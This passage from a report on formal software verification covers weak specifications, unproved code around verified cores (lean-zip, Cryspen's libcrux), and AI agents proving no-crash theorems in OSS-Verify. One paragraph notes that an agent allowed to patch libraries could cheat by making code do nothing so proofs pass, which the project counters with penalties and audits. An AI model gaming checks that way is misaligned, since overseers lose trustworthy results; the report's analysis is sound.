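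Silva and colleagues removed much of the manual work by running the original and altered programs on generated inputs. If both satisfy the specification but give different outputs, the specification is weak. One program in their collection calculates how many rungs to add to a ladder, but its specification requires only that the answer not be negative. The original program returns 462 for one ladder, yet a version that always returns 0 also passes verification. They establish that a specification is strong by having Dafny prove that any two outputs the specification accepts for the same input are equal. Of 3,910 verified programs from two research collections, 3,323 (85%) had weak specifications. Many of the programs are small exercises, so the figure is not an estimate for deployed systems.

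Goldweber and colleagues altered the specification instead of the code. If the same code still passes a stricter version, the original may have left out something the developers intended. Using this method, along with automatic checks for unconstrained outputs and small proofs about particular examples, they found ten specification bugs in six real verified systems, including an encryption library from AWS.

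Property-based testing takes less work than any method that needs new proofs. A tester starts with an input and its intended output, checks that the specification accepts the pair, then makes small changes to the output and checks that the specification rejects each one. For the gate, the tester might take a request that a permit rule matches and no forbid rule does, where the intended answer is "allow". When the tester changes the answer to "deny", the shop's first two requirements still accept it, which shows that they leave a gap.

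Feng describes running such tests on 292 specifications from two published Lean benchmarks. The tests flagged 31 as too weak, and the benchmarks' developers acknowledged the problems. One specification was for finding the last position of an item in a sorted list, or −1 if the item is absent. It also accepted −2, because it didn't restrict the answer to possible positions. For an empty list and the item 0, it accepted position 0, because Lean returns a default value of 0 when a program reads past the end of a list of integers.

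These tests need intended outputs, and a person who misunderstands the requirement will supply the wrong ones. The check for alternative outputs also gives false alarms when a task has several right answers. It can't find a requirement about a subject that the specification omits altogether, so changing "allow" to "deny" will never reveal that the gate has no time limit.

### Specifying harm itself

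Engineers can at least write the requirements discussed so far in terms of requests and answers. Some researchers want proofs about harm itself. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), by Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, proposes combining a *world model*, which describes mathematically how an AI system affects its surroundings; a *safety specification*, which defines the acceptable effects; and a *verifier*, which produces a proof that the system meets the specification in that model. The guarantee may be a bound on the probability of harm.

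Dickson (2024), in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, objects that proofs are about symbols, so a guarantee about the physical world depends on how well a model connects those symbols to the world. Dickson argues that for the threats that worry people most, no adequate model exists or is likely to exist soon. To prove that a DNA synthesis machine will never make a dangerous virus, someone would have to predict what any sequence does inside a human body. Even with such a model, they would need accurate data about the present state of the world and would have to keep inspecting the hardware to check that it still matched the proof.

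Supporters reply that an incomplete model can still be useful. Engineers can design it to treat anything uncertain as possibly harmful, and limit the AI system to tasks where such a cautious model still permits useful work. Monitors can compare the model's predictions with what happens and switch to a safe fallback when the two differ. Engineers already prove properties of aircraft collision-avoidance systems this way, under stated limits on how sharply each plane can climb or descend.

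That reply is convincing for aircraft, whose motion follows well-understood physics, but much less so for biology or persuasion, where a model conservative enough to ensure safety might rule out nearly everything. Engineers could instead prove that the DNA machine refuses every sequence resembling an entry on a list of known dangers. This is realistic, but biologists would still have to judge what the list leaves out. The shop's $500 limit is a similar substitute for preventing harm. Dickson's objection hardly affects a proof that the gate enforces the limit, since requests and answers are already symbols, but no theorem about the gate can establish that refunds under $500 are harmless.

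## Code outside the proof

Even with the right specification and a complete proof, the shop's gate runs among software that nobody has proved anything about. Engineers call the line between code that a proof covers and code that it does not the *verification boundary*. Kobeissi (2026), in *Verification Theatre*, points out that every formally verified system has one, and studies what happens when developers do not make clear where it lies. For the gate, these parts would usually fall outside:

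| Part | How the gate could fail |
|---|---|
| Compiler | It turns the proved source code into machine code that behaves differently. |
| Runtime (support code that manages memory and files) | An enormous request overruns a block of memory. |
| Hardware | A processor instruction does not do what its manual describes. |
| Parser | It reads "1,200" as 1.2, so the gate approves a refund of $1.20 and the shop pays $1,200. |
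| Wrapper (code that calls the gate and acts on the answer) | It treats an error as "allow". |
| Alternative build | On some processors, a faster and unproved version of the matching code runs instead. |
| Configuration | Staff leave the gate in a trial mode that records refusals but does not enforce them. |

The gate's theorems stay true in every row, so rechecking the proof would not reveal any of these faults.

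### Moving the boundary

Engineers can extend proofs to cover more of the system. Verified Garbage (2026) is an experimental cryptography library that removes the need to trust the compiler. Language models wrote its algorithms in assembly language, the readable form of machine instructions, for six families of processor. Lean proofs establish that each algorithm computes what its specification requires and that its running time does not depend on secrets. As with the Signal proofs, a buyer still has to trust the description of each processor.

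Extending a proof to new code can expose faults in that code. *Scaling Verification of Cryptographic Software with Aeneas, Rust, and Lean* (2026) gives an example from SHAKE, a hash function with output of any length. A Rust routine wrote this output in blocks of eight bytes, with loose bytes at either end. If a call began partway through a block, the routine went back to the start of the output and overwrote the bytes it had just produced. Programs that request all their output in one call never trigger the fault, but ML-KEM and ML-DSA, two recent standards for exchanging keys and signing messages that are designed to resist quantum computers, use several calls. The AI agent writing the proof could not complete it for calls that began partway through a block, so it drafted a bug report and suggested a one-line fix.

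Alternative builds are easy to overlook because they share a name and version number with the code in the proof. Fast libraries often contain several versions of one routine, some of them using SIMD instructions, which process several numbers at once. *An AI Approach to Verified Production Cryptographic Libraries* (2026) describes an AI system that wrote a full set of proofs for existing code in 11.4 hours, at a recorded cost of $467. The proofs cover the portable version of the code but none of the SIMD versions. In November 2026, RustSec (2026), a database of security advisories for Rust software, listed an arithmetic bug in the curve25519-dalek library's version for AVX-512, a set of SIMD instructions.

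### lean-zip

In early 2026, ten AI agents rewrote zlib, a widely used compression library, in Lean and proved theorems about the result, called lean-zip. Lean's developers presented it as code that an AI had "proved correct". One of the main theorems covers any data smaller than a gigabyte:

decompress(compress(data)) = data

This theorem would also hold for a program that copied its input and compressed nothing. It applies only to files that lean-zip's own compressor produced, whereas an attacker would send files made some other way. Other lean-zip proofs cover the compression format itself. By June, the theorem took a maximum output size as a parameter instead of using a fixed limit of one gigabyte.

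*Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* (kirancodes.me) describes how a blogger gave the code to a Claude agent over a weekend in April. The blogger first removed all the theorems and documentation, in case knowing that the code was verified made the agent give up. Claude ran 16 fuzzers in parallel on six entry points to the library, including those for opening ZIP files and compressing data. It also built versions with sanitizers and wrote 48 hostile files modelled on old zlib vulnerabilities. The fuzzers ran the program 105,823,818 times in about 19 hours.

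They found no memory errors in lean-zip's own code, but they did find one in Lean's runtime. To store n bytes, the runtime allocates 24 + n, using the extra bytes for bookkeeping. On a 64-bit machine, numbers wrap around to zero at 2⁶⁴, so if a file's stated size is 2⁶⁴ − 1 bytes, the sum comes to 23. The runtime reserves a block of about that size, then reads data into it as though it were enormous, overwriting the memory that follows. This is a *heap buffer overflow*, which attackers can sometimes use to take over a program. A 156-byte ZIP file was enough to trigger it. When the post appeared, the flaw was in every version of Lean 4 released so far, and a fix was awaiting approval.

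The second bug was in lean-zip's parser for ZIP headers, which nobody had proved any theorem about. The parser passed the size given in the header to the function that reads the file, without checking it against the file's real length. A 156-byte file with a header giving a size of several exabytes made the program run out of memory and crash. The standard `unzip` tool checks the size first.

The clean result for the other code is impressive, but it is not entirely due to the theorems. Lean manages memory automatically and normally checks each array access, so a Lean program with no theorems about it should also have few memory errors. The theorems mainly establish that the output is right, which the sanitizers did not test.

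In the Hacker News thread *Lean proved this program correct; then I found a bug* (bumbledraven, 2026), a commenter called ctmnt objected to the blog post's headline, pointing out that the blogger had found no error in the proved code and said so at the end of the post. The headline does wrongly suggest that the proof was faulty. But the blogger was answering an announcement that, in the post's paraphrase, promised correctness "end to end". That overstated what the proof covered, because a user who opens a hostile file runs the parser and the runtime along with the proved code.

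Low-level code can also undermine a proof assistant. *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026), by the security firm Trail of Bits, shows a short piece of nonsense that Lean 4.33.1 displayed as a checked proof. The kernel was sound, but a function that extracts parts of strings had a bug, which affected every stable version up to that one. The firm found the bug while trying out a new way of reviewing code with GPT-5.6, and Lean's developers have since patched it.

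### What Cryspen claimed

The company Cryspen develops libcrux, a cryptographic library written in Rust. Signal's post-quantum encryption uses libcrux's ML-KEM code. The page with Cryspen's *Security Policy* calls libcrux "The Formally Verified Cryptography Library", but the policy describes the library as pre-release and lists no supported version. Symbolic Software's *On the Promises of ‘High-Assurance’ Cryptography* (2026) quotes Cryspen as offering "the highest level of assurance" and calling the library "free of bugs".

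Cryspen was more careful in its technical pages. In 2025, its description of *libcrux-ml-kem* (2024) listed a portable version of the code, one for Intel's AVX2 instructions and one for ARM processors. It listed parts of the portable and AVX2 versions as verified, but no part of the ARM version.

Kobeissi, who works at Symbolic Software, reported thirteen vulnerabilities in libcrux and a related library, hpke-rs. By his count, nine were in unverified code and four were in the specifications and proofs. Symbolic Software is not neutral, since it sells security audits and later released a competitor to hpke-rs. But most of the vulnerabilities are easy to check against the published code, and Cryspen has fixed several.

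### A fault outside the boundary

Symbolic Software's *Even More Bugs in Cryspen’s libcrux* (2026) describes a signature check that could never reject anything. An ML-DSA signature contains a list of numbers, and the standard requires verifiers to reject the signature if any number is too large. In the smallest version of ML-DSA, the numbers must stay below 130,994. Cryspen's code doubled one constant, which raised the limit to 262,066. The signature format cannot represent a number above 131,072, so every number passed.

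Honest signers never produce such numbers, but a malicious signer could, and libcrux would then accept a signature that other programs reject. A gate that checks refunds would have a similar flaw if its spending limit were higher than any refund it could receive. The function was in a module that Cryspen's build listed as unproved, along with all the top-level code for signing and verifying. The 27 modules listed as verified contained lower-level parts such as arithmetic and encoding.

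Other faults also fit the table at the start of this section. When a decryption routine correctly reported an invalid message, the wrapper that called it crashed the whole program. Someone had commented out the line that handled the error correctly. On ARM processors without certain instructions, a fallback passed the wrong arguments to a hash function, so the same seed produced different keys on different machines. A byte-order mistake made decryption fail for some Signal users.

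The worst fault was probably in hpke-rs, which numbered messages with a 32-bit counter. The number must never repeat under one key, because a repeat lets an attacker read or forge messages. In test builds, Rust stops a program whose counter overflows, but in the builds that customers run, this counter silently went back to zero after about 4.3 billion messages. That would take 136 years at one message a second, but only five days at 10,000 a second.

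### A fault in the specification

Cryspen checks its proofs with F*, a language for writing specifications that an automatic solver compares with the code. Symbolic Software's *We Found Bugs in Cryspen's Verified Code* reports three faults in this material, including one involving rounding.

To save space, ML-KEM shrinks numbers between 0 and 3,328 to d bits and later expands them again. To expand a number y, the standard multiplies it by 3,329, divides by 2ᵈ and rounds to the nearest whole number. Programmers do this by adding half the divisor before dividing and then dropping the remainder:

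⌊(3329·y + 2ᵈ⁻¹) / 2ᵈ⌋

The F* specification added 1,664 instead, which is right for shrinking, where the divisor is 3,329. With d = 4 and y = 1, the standard gives 208 and the specification gives 312. The specification is plainly wrong, but Symbolic Software slightly overstates the error when it writes that the two disagree on every input. With d = 11, they agree on 1,408 of the 2,048 possible inputs.

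The Rust program rounds correctly, so any attempt to prove that it matched the specification should have failed and revealed the specification's mistake. But the build settings made F* accept the proofs in the module linking the program to the specification without checking them. The project's status file nevertheless listed that module as verified.

A second specification left out a conversion between two ways of representing the data, and the same setting hid the error. The third fault was a lemma stating that 12-bit numbers, which go up to 4,095, always fit in a single bit. Cryspen's build skipped slow proofs by default, including the proof of this lemma. Symbolic Software searched the project and found no automated job that enabled them.

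The fourth fault, from ML-DSA, is harder to catch because a full check would also have missed it. The specification defined the product of x and y as x times x. F* never used this definition, because the developers had hidden it from the solver and written separate axioms for how multiplication behaves. Those axioms describe real multiplication, so the proofs that used them may well hold for the real processor. But the axioms contradict the definition, and in principle anything can be proved from a contradiction.

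None of the four faults changes what the program computes, but they matter because people had relied on these proofs as evidence. Kobeissi's abstract describes all four as faults in formally verified specification and proof code. It would be more accurate to say that the first three involved proofs that were documented as complete but had not been completed.

flyingpenguin's blog post *RustSec Integrity Breach Hides Dangerous Crypto Flaw*, which takes Kobeissi's side, puts the share of deployed ML-KEM code that had checked proofs at 58.4%, and at zero for the ARM version, which phones use. The ARM figure is consistent with the 2025 description of the library, which did not claim that version was verified, but few people who read "formally verified" on the front page would have expected it.

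### Translation from Rust to F*

F* cannot read Rust, so Cryspen uses a tool called hax to translate Rust into F*. Symbolic Software's *The Verification Facade* examines this translation, which consists of 35 transformations that nobody has verified. The firm's researchers wrote small programs whose F* versions passed or appeared sound even though the proofs missed something important. These were demonstrations, not bugs in libcrux.

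The cipher ChaCha20, for example, repeatedly rotates the bits of a number by 16, 12, 8 and 7 places. The F* library declares that rotation takes a number and returns a number, but doesn't specify which number. A cipher that rotated by 15, 11, 7 and 6 places would therefore pass verification just as easily. Ordinary tests would catch the wrong rotations at once, because ChaCha20 has published examples with known answers.

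Another demonstration relies on the same difference between builds that hid the counter fault in hpke-rs. Arithmetic that overflows stops the program in the F* version and in Rust's test builds, but in the builds customers run, the program continues with a wrong number. The proof carries over to those builds only if every caller, including unproved ones, respects the stated limits, so that overflow never occurs.

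Symbolic Software also confirmed by experiment that hax correctly handles simple arithmetic and fixed-length loops, which make up much of the low-level code in a cryptographic library.

*cross checking post quantum kem part 2* provides some independent evidence about the running program. It reports comparing libcrux's ML-KEM with other implementations in about 10 million runs and finding no disagreements. The comparison is useful partly because Signal uses C code that further tools generate from Cryspen's Rust, so mistakes could enter after the F* proofs.

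### Cryspen's reply

Bhargavan (2026), Cryspen's chief research scientist, responded on 12 February, a week after the first criticisms, in *The strengths and limits of formal verification*. Bhargavan wrote that Cryspen's guarantees cover only the verified modules, and that users must also trust F*, hax, the Rust compiler and the system libraries. Bhargavan took personal responsibility for the faulty ARM fallback, which had never run on the newer machines used for testing. Cryspen also began rewriting its documentation to be more precise.

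The reply's best evidence is the record of HACL*, an older library that Bhargavan helped to build and that Firefox and Linux both use. A tool generates 135,000 lines of C from the library's 245,000 lines of verified F*. Another 1,800 lines of C, about 1.3% of the total, are support code. Between 2017 and 2026, the developers twice found mistakes in the specifications. More often, users found bugs in the support code, for instance on kinds of machine that the project did not test. Bhargavan is describing a library he worked on, but outside developers have reviewed and tested the code for years, so a serious fault in the proved part would have had a good chance of being found.

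Bhargavan also wrote that "no bugs have been found in the verified code" of libcrux. In response, Symbolic Software published the three specification and proof faults it had found. Bhargavan's statement is still true if "code" means the program that runs, because the Rust was correct in each case, but that offers little reassurance to a customer who relied on the status file.

Symbolic Software also complained that the reply did not mention hpke-rs, and that Cryspen had closed Symbolic Software's proposed fixes and blocked its account before adopting the fixes. An advisory from Cryspen (2026), published on the day of the reply, credits Kobeissi with first reporting two of the faults, including the crashing wrapper. Cryspen fixed the signature check and a related fault on 4 March, again crediting Kobeissi. According to flyingpenguin, Cryspen had filed advisories for the disputed issues by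 25 March, with the severity ratings Kobeissi had proposed. Cryspen's policy is now to issue an advisory for every release that fixes a bug. Symbolic Software's update of 6 March records the two fixes to the signature code but none to the multiplication specification.

### The comparison with Amazon

Kobeissi found the same kinds of gaps in AWS's verified cryptography, but thought AWS managed them better. Red Sky Alliance's *When Computer-Proven Security Leaves Room for Doubt*, a summary of the paper, lists three differences. AWS describes its proofs as covering portions of its libraries, reruns them automatically whenever the code changes, and keeps machine-readable records of what it has verified on each platform.

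The ML-KEM code in AWS's library comes from an open-source project called mlkem-native. Its description attaches a different claim to each part. A bounded model checker, which does for C roughly what Kani does for Rust, has checked the C code, and proofs in the proof assistant HOL Light cover all the assembly for ARM and Intel processors. Slides that Amazon Web Services (2026) presented in May give the numbers, including those for a sister project on ML-DSA:

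| Code | Property | ML-KEM proofs | ML-DSA proofs |
|---|---|---|---|
| C | memory safety and type safety | 191 | 193 |
| Assembly | right result, memory safety, timing independent of secrets | 36 | 27 |

384 of the 447 proofs do not establish that the code computes the right answer. A vendor could truthfully advertise 447 proofs without telling buyers that most of them rule out only memory and type errors.

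The project also publishes a long document on the scope, assumptions and risks of its proofs, and mlkem-native's developers invite readers to report any risk they have missed. A similar document for s2n-bignum, AWS's library of arithmetic routines, explains that a proof links a specification to a model of the processor, and that people have to assume both correspond to something real. Engineers can use these documents to find out where to look for flaws, which the code may still have. ICMC's *Understanding Formal Verification* (2026), the outline of a conference talk, uses mlkem-native as a case study in what a chosen method can fail to catch.

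Kobeissi proposes an audit for finding such gaps in other projects. It needs only a text editor and a command line. The auditor lists the modules that the build accepts without proof, compares the specifications with the published standard, confirms that the solver runs, and reads the project's marketing. The second step would have caught the rounding constant, and the third would have shown that the lemma about 12-bit numbers had never been checked.

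### Older studies of verified software

The kirancodes.me post compares the lean-zip result with a 2011 study in which Yang and colleagues tested C compilers using a program called Csmith. It generated random C programs, compiled each with several compilers and compared how the compiled versions behaved. One of the compilers was CompCert, which has a machine-checked proof that its main stages preserve the meaning of a program. Csmith found errors in CompCert's unverified front end, which reads the source text, and none in the verified optimisation stages.

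Csmith found no errors in CompCert's optimiser. This is good evidence, because many of the errors it found in other compilers were in optimisation. Yang and colleagues spent about six years of processor time testing CompCert. By early 2011, its development version was the only compiler they had tested for which Csmith could not find any wrongly compiled code.

Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues (2017), in *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems*, found 16 bugs in three such systems, IronFleet, Verdi and Chapar, by reading the code and testing it. Some of the bugs crashed servers or gave clients wrong results. They found none in the protocols that the developers had proved correct. Most of the bugs came from false assumptions at the interface between proved and unproved code, such as how the operating system or the network would behave. The team then built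 a testing toolkit for that interface that could detect 13 of the 16 bugs.

These were research prototypes, and their interface code may have had less testing than a commercial product would get. Still, the interface accounted for most of the problems, though it was a small part of what the proofs assumed to be correct. If the shop can pay for a week of testing after buying a verified gate, it should spend most of that week on the parser, the wrapper and the builds that customers run.

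### A correct component in the wrong place

All these faults are in software that someone could, with enough work, bring inside a proof. A component's place in a larger system is different, because staff can change it in an afternoon. For example, a test environment in Anthropic's September 2026 incident report was described as isolated, but a misconfiguration had connected it to the internet.

Suppose that environment had used a sandbox with a complete proof, down to the machine code, that programs inside it can reach only the addresses on an approved list. If someone put the whole internet on the list, the sandbox would correctly let programs reach any address. If someone ran the program on a machine outside the sandbox, the proof would not apply to it. The shop could make the same kind of mistake by giving its agent a payment password for a quick trial and forgetting to withdraw it.

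Engineers can analyse configuration files by exhaustive search or proof, and for large networks they probably should. The result holds only until somebody edits the files or connects a machine that they do not mention. A cruder check can run before each session. A script inside the environment tries to reach an outside address, and the session starts only if the attempt fails. For the shop, the script would attempt a one-cent refund without going through the gate. The script tests only the routes its programmer thought of, but it does so on the system that is about to run.

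## Testing and proof compared on the same code

Bug counts from different projects are hard to compare. Specula found 249 bugs across 48 systems, while Fuzzilli's reports led to 37 fixes in a single JavaScript engine that Google had fuzzed for years. In a few projects, engineers have used two or more methods on the same code, which gives a better idea of what each one adds.

The largest comparison is OSS-Verify, which Anthropic and the company Theorem announced on 22 October 2026. Google's OSS-Fuzz service continuously fuzzes open-source libraries, using harnesses that the libraries' developers maintain. OSS-Verify turns each of those harnesses into a theorem.

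### From fuzz harness to theorem

A typical harness receives a string of bytes, passes it to a few of the library's functions and returns. A fuzzer searches for a string that makes the program crash. To prove the library safe in the same sense, someone has to show that no such string exists. Lim, Tu and colleagues (2026), in *Pre-QED*, describe how OSS-Verify does this:

1. Compile the library and its harness into a single program for RISC-V, an open processor design. For C and C++ code, switch on sanitizers.
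2. Combine the machine code with mathematical descriptions of a RISC-V processor and a Linux process. A tool generates the theorem from these, so nobody writes a specification by hand.
3. Have a Claude agent write a proof in Rocq, and have Rocq's kernel check it.
4. If the agent finds a real bug, it patches the library. The tool then generates a new theorem about the patched program, and the agent proves that one instead.

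The theorem has this form:

for every input x under 64 MB and every environment e: run(x, e) ends normally

A run that ends normally has no crash, memory error, failed assertion or endless loop. The environment includes where the program's data is stored in memory and how the operating system responds to its calls. The number of possible inputs has more than 150 million digits, so a fuzzer can try only a negligible share of them.

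The comparison is unusually fair because the proof and the fuzzer use the same harness and much the same oracle. They differ mainly in how many cases they cover. Some harnesses also check the library's answers, for example by compressing data, decompressing it and comparing the result with the original, and the theorem then includes that check. Without such a check, a run that returns a wrong answer counts as ending normally, so a permission gate that allowed every request could pass.

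Letting the agent patch the library also lets it cheat, because a library that returns immediately without doing anything never crashes. Lim and colleagues report that OSS-Verify penalises patches, gives the agent extra credit for proving which inputs a patch affects, and logs every patch for an audit.

### Bugs that fuzzing had missed

The agents proved theorems for 239 harnesses in 123 libraries and found hundreds of bugs in the process. Some had gone undetected for years, according to Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026). OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026), a Russian news report, mentions a buffer overflow in libexpat, a widely used library for reading XML files.

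Some of the bugs appear only with inputs of tens of megabytes, which fuzzers rarely try. Suppose a fuzzer runs 1,000 one-kilobyte inputs a second. If the time per byte stays the same, a 20-megabyte input takes 20 seconds, so the fuzzer can try only 4,320 a day instead of 86 million short ones. A proof can treat the length as an unknown, so it doesn't have to examine long inputs one at a time.

The result is strong evidence that code with a clean fuzzing record can still contain many bugs, since hundreds remained that the existing harnesses could in principle trigger. It doesn't show that proof finds more bugs than fuzzing, because OSS-Fuzz had already tested these libraries and developers had fixed much of what it found before the agents began searching.

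Testing can also come after proof, as it did for lean-zip. The agents that wrote it had already proved their theorems when, according to kirancodes.me, fuzzing exposed an overflow in Lean's runtime, which those theorems did not cover. OSS-Verify's theorem covers the whole compiled program, including the support code linked into it, so an overflow there would make the proof fail.

Exhaustive checking doesn't always find more bugs. The Kani campaign that Cook and colleagues describe found no new memory-safety vulnerability in the Rust standard library. Rust's compiler excludes many memory errors, so the risk is concentrated in the roughly 10,500 functions that are marked unsafe or use unsafe code internally. C has no such protection, so OSS-Verify's C libraries probably had more bugs left to find.

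### What the proofs cost and cover

EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) reports that the work took a few weeks. OpenNET reports that the proofs total about 180 million lines of Rocq. A program of 18,000 instructions needed around 600,000 lines, or about 33 per instruction. A language model has to write all of these lines, and Lim and colleagues say the cost of that computing is one of the things that must fall before proof can become as routine as fuzzing.

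The theorems apply only to single-threaded programs with a fixed memory budget, so they don't cover the kind of races that a model checker finds. They also apply only to RISC-V programs, while the shop's servers probably have Intel or ARM processors. Most of the source code is the same for all these processors, which is a good reason to expect the results to hold on the shop's servers too. However, the theorems can't cover the faster routines that many libraries contain for other processors.

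A buyer also needs to know which version of a library the proof covers. If the agent had to patch the library, the proof applies to the patched code, and the buyer benefits only by installing the patch. EconoTimes reports that Anthropic is publishing the proofs for harnesses that needed no code changes, along with the specifications of those the agents failed to prove. Lim and colleagues found public proofs for 32 of the 123 libraries. An auditor can rerun those proofs but has to rely on Anthropic's claims about the other libraries.

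### A true theorem about a faulty library

Reusing fuzz harnesses for proof saves a lot of work, but their developers wrote them to feed bytes to a library quickly. Lim and colleagues object that a typical harness calls a few functions in one fixed order, so a theorem proved with it covers only programs that use the library in exactly that way.

Their example is a small library for reading a stream of data in pieces. A program opens the stream, reads from it as many times as it likes, and closes it. The library records the stream's capacity, which is its total number of bytes, and the current position. Each read should copy

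min(requested, capacity − position)

bytes. The faulty library copies

min(requested, capacity)

Suppose a program opens a stream of 64 bytes and twice asks for 40:

| Read | Position | Bytes left | Bytes requested | Bytes copied | Bytes past the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0 | 64 | 40 | 40 | 0 |
| Second | 40 | 24 | 40 | 40 | 16 |

The last 16 bytes come from whatever happens to be next in memory, which could be another customer's data.

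The fuzz harness opens a stream, requests 64 bytes once and closes it. That read starts at position 0, where the two formulas give the same number. So the theorem is true, and Rocq's kernel would correctly accept a proof of it for every input under 64 MB. Neither that proof nor fuzzing with this harness, however long it ran, would reveal the bug.

Lim and colleagues made up this library, so it is no guide to how often real libraries have the problem. They do provide some evidence on that. For 29 of the libraries with public proofs, they counted how many of the functions offered to programmers appear in the harness, and compared this with harnesses of their own:

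| Library | Fuzz harness | New harness |
|---|---|---|
| cJSON | 6.5% | 100.0% |
| libpcap | 9.4% | 88.7% |
| bzip2 | 33.3% | 100.0% |
| zlib | 58.0% | 93.2% |
| Average of all 29 | 22.1% | 89.3% |

The figures for the fuzz harnesses probably understate what the proofs cover, because a function that appears in a harness may call many others, and the proof has to cover those too. Two of the fuzz harnesses score 0.0%, although each must run some of its library's code. But a harness can refer to every function and still call each only once.

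Anthropic's claim was about particular entry points, and EconoTimes says the guarantee doesn't rule out other bugs in the libraries. The criticism is about the phrase "verified library", which many people would take to mean that any program can safely use the library. The public proofs don't come close to establishing that for the 29 libraries in the table.

### A harness for every legal sequence of calls

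Lim and colleagues propose replacing fuzz harnesses with *verification harnesses*, which treat the input as a list of instructions for using the library. In the example, each instruction starts with two bytes. The first selects an operation (0 for open, 1 for read, 2 for close) and the second gives a length. The input

0, 64, [64 bytes of data], 1, 40, 1, 40

opens a 64-byte stream and reads 40 bytes from it twice. These 70 bytes trigger the overrun, so a fuzzer could now find the bug, and an attempt to prove the new theorem would fail.

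Simply allowing any operation at any time would not work. Reading from a closed stream can crash the program, but the fault is then in the code that made the call. The harness therefore records whether a stream is open, and skips a read or a close when none is. Lim and colleagues write such rules in *linear-time temporal logic*, a notation for statements about sequences of events. The rule for reading is

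(¬read W open) ∧ G(close ⇒ X(¬read W open))

where G means "at every step", X means "at the next step", and "a W b" means that a holds until b happens, if b ever does. In words, there is no read before the first open, and after each close there is no read until the next open.

AI agents extract the rules from a library's code and documentation, write the harness, and check that the two agree. They produced 234 rules for the 29 libraries, and Lim and colleagues reviewed each harness by hand. They left out OpenSSL and Mbed TLS, encryption libraries with more than 2,000 functions each, because nobody could properly review a harness of that size. A stronger guarantee would be especially useful for these libraries.

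The goal is a theorem about every program that uses the library correctly, but the example harness doesn't quite cover them all. It sets the length of each read to a byte modulo 64, so it never requests exactly 64 bytes, which is legal and is what the original fuzz harness requests. A single byte also sets the length of the stream, limiting it to 255 bytes, and only one stream can be open at a time. This harness would therefore miss a bug that needs tens of megabytes of data. The harnesses for real libraries may not have these limits, but an auditor would have to read the code to find out.

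Better harnesses also help testers who aren't interested in proofs. Lim and colleagues found new bugs when they fuzzed the libraries with the new harnesses. The shop could use the same idea on its gate. Two $400 refunds on one order are each within the rules, and only their total is a problem, so a harness that sends a single request can't expose it. A harness could do so by decoding its input into a series of requests, provided someone has also written down the limit for each order.

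*Towards Agentic Proof Harness Engineering* (2026) describes a related tool for C programs. A coding agent writes the harness, and separate checks guard against harnesses that hide real failures or raise false ones. Existing verifiers used these harnesses to expose past assertion failures in curl, which transfers data over networks, and libuv, which handles input and output for other programs. This is an encouraging start, though finding known bugs is easier than finding new ones.

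### Why the larger theorem is harder to prove

A fuzz harness makes a few calls to a library that has just started up, so a prover can follow them one by one. A verification harness keeps going for as long as there is input, and each call starts from whatever state the previous ones left behind. The prover needs an invariant that holds before and after every call. For the stream library, the invariant is

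position ≤ capacity

and the proof has three parts:

1. Opening a stream sets the position to 0, so the invariant holds at the start.
2. A correct read moves the position forward by at most capacity − position, so the new position is at most the capacity. The read also copies only bytes that exist.
3. Closing the stream leaves no position to worry about.

By induction, no sequence of calls, however long, can run past the end. With the faulty formula, the second part fails because a read from position 40 moves the position to 80, beyond the capacity of 64.

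In a real library, the invariant has to describe linked structures in memory, which part of the program owns each one, and how the structures and their ownership relate to the harness's record of what is open. The agent has to discover these facts and then prove them about machine code, which lacks the names and data types a programmer would use to explain them. Lim and colleagues have not proved the theorems for their harnesses, so the broad guarantee is not yet established. They published the theorems as challenges for other people's agents.

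Some evidence suggests that agents can do this. *Extending concurrent separation logic to the hardware level* (2026) reports a proof by AI agents about all of xv6, a small operating-system kernel, together with the program running on top of it. A kernel keeps much state from one call to the next, and this proof also deals with concurrency. It took 102 days, including building the framework, and 1.6 million lines of Rocq for 8,725 instructions. This is 183 lines per instruction, compared with 33 for OSS-Verify. The two projects use different methods, so the ratio is only a rough sign of how much more proof a broader theorem needs.

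The xv6 work found 11 bugs in the kernel, some of which could crash it, and one in the mathematical description of the RISC-V processor. OSS-Verify's theorems depend on the same kind of description, so a mistake there could affect all 239 of them.

### Cedar

Amazon's Cedar combines proof and testing in a process its developers call *verification-guided development*. They prove theorems about a Lean model of the engine, and use random tests to compare the model with the Rust program that customers run. They use property-based tests for parts with no Lean model, such as the parser.

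In their 2024 paper, Disselkoen and colleagues reported that work on the proofs had exposed 4 bugs, all in Cedar's validator, and that the two kinds of random test had exposed another 21 in various parts of Cedar. The methods were used to look for different things, so the bug counts don't measure their relative effectiveness.

The validator checks policies in advance, and its guarantee covers every policy it accepts. If the validator's design is wrong, the Lean model and the Rust program can contain the same mistake and agree on every test. An attempt to prove the guarantee will fail, and the failure shows where the design is wrong. These bugs matter for safety because Cedar ignores a forbid rule when its evaluation ends in an error. If the validator wrongly accepts a rule that can fail this way, Cedar may allow a request that the rule was meant to stop.

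No theorem about the Lean model can reveal a mistake in the Rust code, but a comparison test will if the generator produces an input that triggers it. Kani later found a crash in the Rust code that the comparison tests had missed. So proof, comparison testing and model checking with Kani have each found faults in Cedar that another of the three missed or could not have found.

Cedar's developers still use the method in 2026, but writing such a model now takes less work. Andrews and Zhang (2026), in *Formalizing CPython*, had Claude Opus 5.5 agents copy functions from CPython, the program that runs most Python code, into Lean. The agents test each copy against the real Python on tens of thousands of inputs before trying to prove anything about it, and a second agent reviews the result. By 9 November, 4,071 functions had passed this review, about 16% of the CPython code that has anything to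 check.

Cedar's model describes what the engine should do, so when tests find a difference between the model and the Rust code, the Rust often has a bug. Andrews and Zhang's copies follow CPython line by line, including its mistakes, so a difference means that the copy is wrong. CPython's bugs emerge later, when an agent tries and fails to prove that a faithful copy behaves sensibly. This produced 418 bug reports. Most are minor, but about 55 describe ways for ordinary Python code to crash the interpreter or corrupt its memory.

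Testing can also check a specification when proof can't. In the OSS-Verify work, Claude wrote an interpreter in Rust for a subset of Python and used Verus to prove that it follows a formal specification of CPython's behavior. Nobody can prove that this specification is right because Python has no official mathematical definition, so the researchers ran more than 1.7 million random programs on both the new interpreter and CPython. OpenNET reports that the results agreed in 99.95% of cases and that known edge cases caused all the differences, which affected about 850 programs.

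### An early comparison of costs

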